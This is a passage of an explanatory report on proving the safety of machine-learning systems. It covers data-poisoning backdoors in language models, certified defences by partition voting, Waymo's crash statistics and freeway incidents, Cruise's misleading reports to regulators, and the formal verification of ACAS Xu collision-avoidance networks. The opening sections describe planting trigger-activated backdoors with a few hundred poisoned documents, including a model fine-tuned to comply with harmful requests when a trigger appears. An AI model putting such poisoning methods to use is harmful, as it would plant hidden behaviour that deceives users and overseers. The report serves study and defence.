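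The researchers tested for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was meant to write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a gauge of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text, and in every model with 250 poisoned documents in its training data, the rise had passed 200 by the end of training. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

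Model size made almost no difference to how well the attack worked, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens in the smallest models and only 0.00016 per cent in the largest. When the team fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, a hundredfold increase in clean examples likewise hardly changed the result. The poisoned model also did about as well as a clean one on standard tests of ability, as expected, since those tests do not contain the trigger.

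Gibberish is a nuisance that a user would notice at once. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to train into a model. Souly and colleagues also did not examine whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

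Carrying the number over to medical falsehoods would also be a mistake. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review from January 2026, does something close to this when it argues that the absolute number of poisoned samples, rather than their percentage, determines whether an attack succeeds across medical AI in general. That seems too quick, because nothing in the clean text contradicts a nonsense trigger that appears nowhere in it, whereas a false claim about vaccines competes with every true statement about vaccines in the training data. For false claims, the percentage may well matter.

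Later evidence on how long such poison lasts is mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. After pretraining, the bias was about as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. This is more encouraging than the New York result, in which instruction tuning did not help. But the two teams planted different kinds of content and measured different things, and Graf and colleagues used small models.

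A model of normal overall quality may still carry a planted falsehood, because a small share of poisoned text has little effect on overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this effect in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly *C*ε*ᵃ*, where ε is the poisoned share of the text, and *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how far training has gone. They prove that *a* should be 2 under smooth, well-behaved conditions, so that a tenth of the poison causes a hundredth of the increase. Their own models did not follow that rule, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data, but the increase still shrinks towards zero as ε does. They also used larger shares than an attacker with a specific aim would need, so such an attack could affect overall quality even less.

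### A defence by majority vote

Tests look for poison after the fact, but a theorem can bound in advance the effect of a given number of poisoned samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first such guarantee for classifiers against an attacker who can add or remove any training samples.

Suppose a hospital wants to sort chest X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal". It splits its old X-rays into 220 parts and trains a separate network on each, instead of training one network on all of them. All 220 networks classify each new X-ray, and the majority label is used. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training image to a part. Levine and Feizi added up the image's pixel values, divided the sum by the number of parts, and used the remainder to choose the part.

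The formula must use only the sample itself. If it depended on the order of the files, one extra image near the start could move all the later ones into different parts and change every network. For the same reason, training must be repeatable, so that the same part always yields the same network. Levine and Feizi sorted the samples before training and fixed the random numbers used in training.

With these precautions, adding or removing one sample changes one part, which changes one network, which changes at most one vote. Let *a* be the number of votes for the winning class and *b* the number for the runner-up. The worst a single change can do is to take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *r* changes, the winner still has at least *a* − *r* votes and the runner-up has at most *b* + *r*. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

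*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, or *r* < (*a* − *b*)/2.

If 160 networks call the new X-ray abnormal and 60 call it normal, the gap is 100 votes, and half of that is 50. After 49 changes, the vote could be as close as 111 to 109. Fifty changes could produce a tie at 110 each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the certificate is 50 if "abnormal" comes first and 49 if it comes second. Altering an image or label counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one sample and adding another, so the same vote certifies the answer against about 25 altered samples.

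The hospital doesn't need a clean copy of its data to use this guarantee. It counts the votes of the networks it has, which may have been trained on poisoned data. If the poisoned data differ from the clean data by no more than 50 insertions and deletions, networks trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, because it holds for any input, including one that contains a trigger.

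However, the certificate protects wrong answers as well as right ones. If 160 networks wrongly classify the X-ray as abnormal, 50 poisoned samples cannot change that either. The hospital also has to judge how many samples an attacker could have reached, which the theorem cannot determine. The theorem would not have helped with the sepsis alarm either, because billing codes that mislabel sepsis affect thousands of records. Those records would land in every part of the training data and skew every network in the same way.

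### The price of a certificate

Each network is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than a network trained on all of it, though voting recovers some of the lost accuracy. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on three standard datasets of small images: 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST), 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and 39,209 German road signs of 43 kinds. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

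| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

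Digits are simple enough that a network can learn something useful from 20 training images, and the certificates are large. Photographs are harder. An ordinary network trained on all 50,000 gets well over 90 per cent right, so the hospital in the example would give up more than 20 points of accuracy for protection against nine bad images. Adding networks raises the certificate's upper limit, which is half their number, but it doesn't help in practice. Networks trained on too little data make different predictions, which narrows the gap between the top two classes.

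The computation was modest at this scale. Training fifty networks for the photographs took about 75 minutes on a single graphics processor, and training 3,000 for the digits took about 13 and a half hours. Every later prediction also requires running all of them. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that voting defences in general may require storing and running thousands of models, and may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

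The certificates cover more altered training examples if the attacker can change only the labels. Each network can then learn general visual features from every image, and needs only the labels in its own part of the data. With this variant, Levine and Feizi certified half of the photographs against 392 wrong labels, while the vote was 89.0 per cent accurate. It is plausible that an attacker could change only the labels in a hospital's data, since the hospital might reasonably trust images straight from its scanners more than diagnoses people typed in later.

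Researchers have since refined the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the networks' portions of the data overlap in a controlled way. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to data whose items are linked, as in a social network. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) may make the most interesting change. Levine and Feizi's count assumes that one bad sample is enough to change a network's vote, but changing some networks' votes would take several. The newer method analyzes the networks' internal workings, which gives much stronger certificates against wrong labels with only a few networks, and its results cast doubt on the need for thousands.

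*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the best possible learner needs *n* clean samples to answer accurately, the number of poisoned samples that a training set of *N* can tolerate is at most roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and most further progress would have to come from networks that learn from fewer examples.

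### Why the certificates stop short of pretraining

None of these methods is close to working at the scale of large language model pretraining. To certify an answer against the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, a vote needs a gap of about 500, which takes at least 500 separately pretrained models, all in agreement. Their largest models had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million each. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

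The voting step is also poorly suited to generated text. *FCert* (2024) notes that existing certified defences are mainly designed for traditional supervised learning, in which each input has one label from a fixed list. Two language models can give the same sound advice in different words, so their votes are split. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calls Deep Partition Aggregation "fundamentally ill-equipped" for this and offers a substitute, which computes how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to force a particular harmful token or phrase. This is progress for fine-tuning, where the datasets are far smaller. But someone has to specify the harmful phrase in advance, and a model could tell a patient that a vaccine is dangerous in countless ways.

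### Planted faults that testing cannot find

Without a certificate, a buyer can only inspect the model, and inspection also has a theoretical limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant faults in it that no practical amount of testing will reveal.

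The theorem concerns a dishonest supplier who controls the training itself. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that someone who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. If the rule that triggers a backdoor reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same procedure, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

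The proof assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the fault. Kaneko notes that in practice these come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

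## Driverless cars and the attempt to prove safety by counting miles

Unlike the sepsis alarm, driverless cars have a public record of the harm they do per mile. The largest record is that of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. In November 2026 California barred the same cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company's figure and the state's decision are compatible, mostly because of the arithmetic of rare events.

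### The rule of three

The lift camera's 3,000 faultless photographs supported a bound of one error in a thousand, and the same reasoning works for miles. If a car has a fixed chance *F* of causing a death in any given mile, whatever happened in the miles before, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)*ⁿ*, which for small *F* is very close to exp(−*nF*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *F* at which

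exp(−*nF*) = 0.05, so *nF* = 2.996, or *F* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three: no events in *n* trials gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n*.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars must drive without a death. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

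Even then, the tester would have shown only that the cars are probably no deadlier than the average human driver. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs data from about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. If they were 5 per cent safer, it would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone.

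Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so far fewer miles are needed to support a claim about them. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would support the same claim about injuries that 275 million miles without a death would support about deaths. To detect a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate, 161 million miles would be enough.

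The formulas have held up better than the assumption of 100 cars. Waymo (2026) had counted 220 million miles by the end of March, and its fleet drove roughly 50 million more in the next three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

### Failure rates too low to test

Proving safety by testing is easier for cars than for aircraft because the target is less strict. If cars average 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 270 times the one-in-a-billion hourly rate that aviation allows for a catastrophic failure condition. In 1993, two pairs of researchers explained why nobody could show that software meets the aviation figure by running it.

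In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but an estimate based on one failure would be very rough.

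Programmers fix the bugs they find during testing, so a program improves as the test goes on. Reliability growth models are meant to account for this improvement by fitting a curve to the failures seen so far and extending it. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

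Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In their data from one command and control system, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. They also cited a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

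A tester also cannot assume that a fix has worked, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repaired program was to run it for a long time again. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's statement that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

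### Starting from the worst prior

The rule of three ignores anything a manufacturer knew before the first mile, whereas Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate. When the record contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who starts with a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, and sees a million miles without a failure should give only even odds that the next million will also be free of failures. A more optimistic prior would give much better odds from the same record, and few people could defend the exact shape of either prior.

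*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) offers a way round this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what he or she is willing to defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim the maker wants to prove.

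Call the engineering goal ε, the assessor's confidence that the car meets it θ, and the claim to be proved *p*, a looser limit than ε. For a record with no deaths, the worst prior has just two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, on the least safe car that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above *p*, on the safest car for which the claim is false, because that is the bad car most likely to produce a clean record. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

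θ exp(−*nε*) / [θ exp(−*nε*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*np*)].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε).

In the main example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of it. With θ at 90 per cent, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ at 10 per cent, it needs 476 million, considerably more than theirs. No mileage can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe it is.

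Under this method, a single death greatly increases the mileage required. For a stricter claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, and an assessor who is 90 per cent confident in the goal, the formula above requires 186 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with one death the requirement is 3.88 billion. The worst prior now assigns the 90 per cent to the car being so close to perfect that it should almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones.

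The drop from 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the 90 per cent prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop. These would contain no machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional means. That seems right for some hazards, but such a backup is little help if stopping is the wrong thing to do. Zhao and colleagues concede that justifying priors strong enough for the reliability people now want from driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem".

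### What Waymo counted

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from crashes reported to police and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes per mile, it weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

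The counts below are worked back from Waymo's published differences. The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own numbers, because they were calculated as if the human benchmark were exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
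| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about a thousand, and luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap. A difference in deaths is much harder to detect. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet just as dangerous would have a 5.2 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. With one death on record, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to pass the same test. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to publish a separate comparison for deaths, but it includes them in the bottom row of the table.

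The benchmark raises more serious questions. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 65 per cent in Los Angeles and 90 per cent in San Francisco, and most of that difference comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is only slightly below Kalra and Paddock's national figure, equivalent to 0.77 injuries per million miles, but the two aren't fairly comparable. The national figure counts injured people rather than crashed vehicles, omits unreported injuries and includes a great deal of easy rural and freeway driving. Waymo is right to prefer local data, though its headline result depends on getting the local adjustments right.

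Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82. Waymo does not apply the correction to the other two rows of the table, which probably makes the human drivers there look safer than they are.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the benchmark includes old cars and people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. That is a fair thing to measure, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver would want a different comparison, for which no public data exist. There is some evidence on the age of the cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than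 drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

Human drivers crash more late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day. The count leaves out harm that involves no collision. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must report.

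Waymo's researchers did much of this work, but they published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash and mileage data and repeat the calculation. None of the objections looks large enough to turn a reduction this size into an increase. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets, in the places and years the data cover.

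### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles to analyse. In the autumn of 2026, its cars repeatedly went wrong on freeways.

Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall notice described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, by the same account, three of its cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. If this order is right, the first fix failed within days. However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, the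 day before the update. Either there were two such incidents or one of the dates is wrong.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit from 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and a car on Highway 280 that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in an incident on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing. It then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second freeway halt of the year.

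On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, which for software generally means an update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One dealt with closed freeway lanes and the other with cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. At the end of November, one still had no fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars earlier that year for much the same fault, after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones.

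None of these events would change the 82 per cent figure. The comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, so it does not include a car that drives between the cones without touching anything.

### What an average can hide

Suppose some hazard, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, comes up in one mile out of every 100,000. In 271.3 million miles, the fleet would encounter it in about 2,700 of them. If no one were injured in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per thousand miles on the injury rate in that situation, nearly 300 times the human benchmark for ordinary driving. Even if the cars were that dangerous around police officers, it would add only about 0.01 to the overall average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

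Like the test-set bound for the sepsis alarm, the rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, so millions of safe miles in central Phoenix are weak evidence of safety on freeways. A freeway has no pedestrians and few junctions, which removes many of the crashes that Waymo avoids best. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96 per cent fewer than the 404 predicted by the benchmark. The reduction for rear-end crashes was only 48 per cent. Mistakes on a freeway also happen at much higher speeds, sometimes with road workers a few feet away.

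Software updates also make test miles harder to interpret. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing safety cases, takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and that each new version needs some road testing. Waymo pools nearly all its miles across versions because smaller samples would give less certain results. It notes that safety researchers have long done the same when studying features such as automatic emergency braking, sometimes combining data from several manufacturers.

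Pooling miles across software versions is a reasonable way to judge whether Waymo has made streets safer so far, but not whether to release next month's version. Suppose a new version drove about 50 million miles without a death over a full quarter, by which time Waymo would probably have replaced it. The rule of three would only put its death rate below 6 per 100 million miles, and that limit is more than five times the human rate.

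A steady record of improvement can't prove that a driverless car is safe either. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 528 disengagements, occasions when control passed from a Waymo test car to its human driver, over 51 months of testing in California. After they corrected the models for past errors, most gave fairly similar predictions of the distance to the next disengagement, about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Zhao and colleagues still warn against relying on such models for rare, serious failures. If the latest update had made the car much worse, the predictions would not reflect it until the next failure.

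### Miles as one part of a safety case

Since miles are not enough, developers combine them with other evidence in a safety case. The main standard for these safety cases is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard is voluntary and sets no minimum mileage or acceptable crash rate. Developers who follow it must state their safety claims, give the argument and evidence for each, and work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, dealing with each item or explaining why it does not apply. An independent assessor then checks the case.

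UL 4600 also requires the developer to keep checking its claims after launch, using measures it calls safety performance indicators. For example, a claim that the car recognises closed lanes might set a limit on how many the fleet may enter per thousand encountered. Exceeding that limit would show that the claim was false, even if nobody had been hurt. Eight incursions in five weeks would show up clearly on such a measure, though they do not appear in the injury statistics.

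Before Waymo releases new software, it tests the candidate against acceptance criteria covering the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. In its safety case, Waymo explains why passing those tests should mean an "absence of unreasonable risk". Some of the evidence comes from simulation, as it does for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, which is a harder standard than the average motorist.

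Engineers can simulate hundreds of deadly situations, which no road test could supply. But they first have to think of each situation or find it in records, and the simulated cones and police officers have to resemble real ones closely enough for the results to apply on real roads.

In Waymo's account, the safety case has to establish that a release is safe enough beforehand, and the 271.3 million miles are used afterwards to check the whole approval process. The company says good results build confidence that the process will work as well when it expands into new areas. This is a better argument than aviation can make for DO-178C, whose connection with good outcomes nobody has managed to isolate. The argument is weakest for new areas, such as freeways. Waymo says it puts every new version through this process, but its cars were still driving into closed lanes months after a recall for the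 same fault.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Waymo's crash counts are based on reports that the company files itself. NHTSA can in principle investigate a false or missing report, but only if someone notices the problem. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is an example of how self-reporting can fail.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

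Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, they met regulators over the next two days and tried to play them the full video, but a poor internet connection disrupted some of the showings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the ground that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following month.

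## Proofs about a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

Unlike a driving record, a mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody has tried. A set of small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft, is a popular test case for such proofs. The networks were an early prototype and were not part of any system in use, so the failures described below put nobody at risk.

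Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is the family of systems meant to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.

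### A table too large for the avionics

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for when to turn. In this model, each action changes the situation with certain probabilities, and each outcome has a penalty, high for a near-collision and lower for a needless alert. The designers then used dynamic programming to score each action in each situation, and the system looks up the action with the best score.

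Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain why the size of this table was a problem. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned it by a factor of 180 by dropping entries where the scores varied smoothly, but that still left 120 million situations with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. Although a phone could hold that easily, certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on older equipment. They thought anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

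Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. Ordinary training minimises the average error in the scores, but the best and second-best actions often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change the advice. They therefore penalised the network more heavily for underestimating the best action's score or overestimating another action's score. When the table advised a turn, the network then gave the same advice 90 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 per cent under ordinary training.

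The resulting network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. The designers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs for each situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

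In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had about 1,451 near mid-air collisions and the table had about 1,472. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state. An engineer could check the table's finite number of entries one at a time, but a network also produces scores for the states between those entries.

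### How Reluplex searches for a violation

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can settle some questions about all of a network's inputs at once. Each of the 45 networks it examined has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum *z* through a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The ReLU outputs max(0, *z*), so it keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

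To prove a property, the user specifies a range of inputs and the outputs that would violate the property. Reluplex then searches for an input in that range that produces a forbidden output. It gives each hidden unit two variables, *z* for the sum going in and *a* for the value coming out. It writes the weighted sums as linear equations, and the input limits and forbidden outputs as linear inequalities. If some set of values satisfies all of these and also makes *a* = max(0, *z*) in every unit, it contains a counterexample. If no such set exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

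The standard simplex algorithm handles the linear part well. The ReLUs are harder because each can be active (*a* = *z*) or inactive (*a* = 0), so trying every combination for 300 units would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex reduces the work by letting variables temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairing them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when repairs to the same unit keep failing.

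A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. It has one input, *x*. The first unit receives *z*₁ = *x*, the second receives *z*₂ = −*x*, and the output is *y* = *a*₁ + *a*₂. Suppose somebody claims that *y* stays below 0.5 whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for an *x* in that range with *y* at 0.5 or more:

1. It starts with every variable at zero. The output *y* is too small, so it raises *y* to 0.5.
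2. The equation *y* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ no longer holds, so it raises *a*₁ to 0.5.
3. Now *a*₁ is 0.5 but *z*₁ is 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. It raises *z*₁ to 0.5.
4. Since *z*₁ = *x*, the input must be 0.5 as well, and *z*₂ must be −0.5. The second unit's output is still 0, as the ReLU rule requires.

Every condition now holds, so *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample and the claim is false. Reluplex found it without splitting any cases.

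Proving a true claim takes more work. Suppose the claim is that *y* never reaches 1.1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output can be anything from 0 to 1, so these limits alone would allow *y* to be as high as 2, and repairs don't settle the question. Reluplex then splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the first unit is active. If it is active, *x* is at least 0, so the second unit's output is 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, *x* is at most 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. Since *y* cannot reach 1.1 in either case, the claim is true.

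That single split also settled the second unit. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others. They gave eight simple queries to five general-purpose solvers, with a four-hour limit for each query, and the most successful solver answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds on the hardest. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) points out that dividing the original network into 45 networks had also helped, although the designers had done it to suit the hardware. However, Reluplex rounds its arithmetic for speed, so its makers could not guarantee its soundness.

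### Ten properties of the prototype

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one.

| | Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, broken in 35 |
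| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best-scoring advice | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
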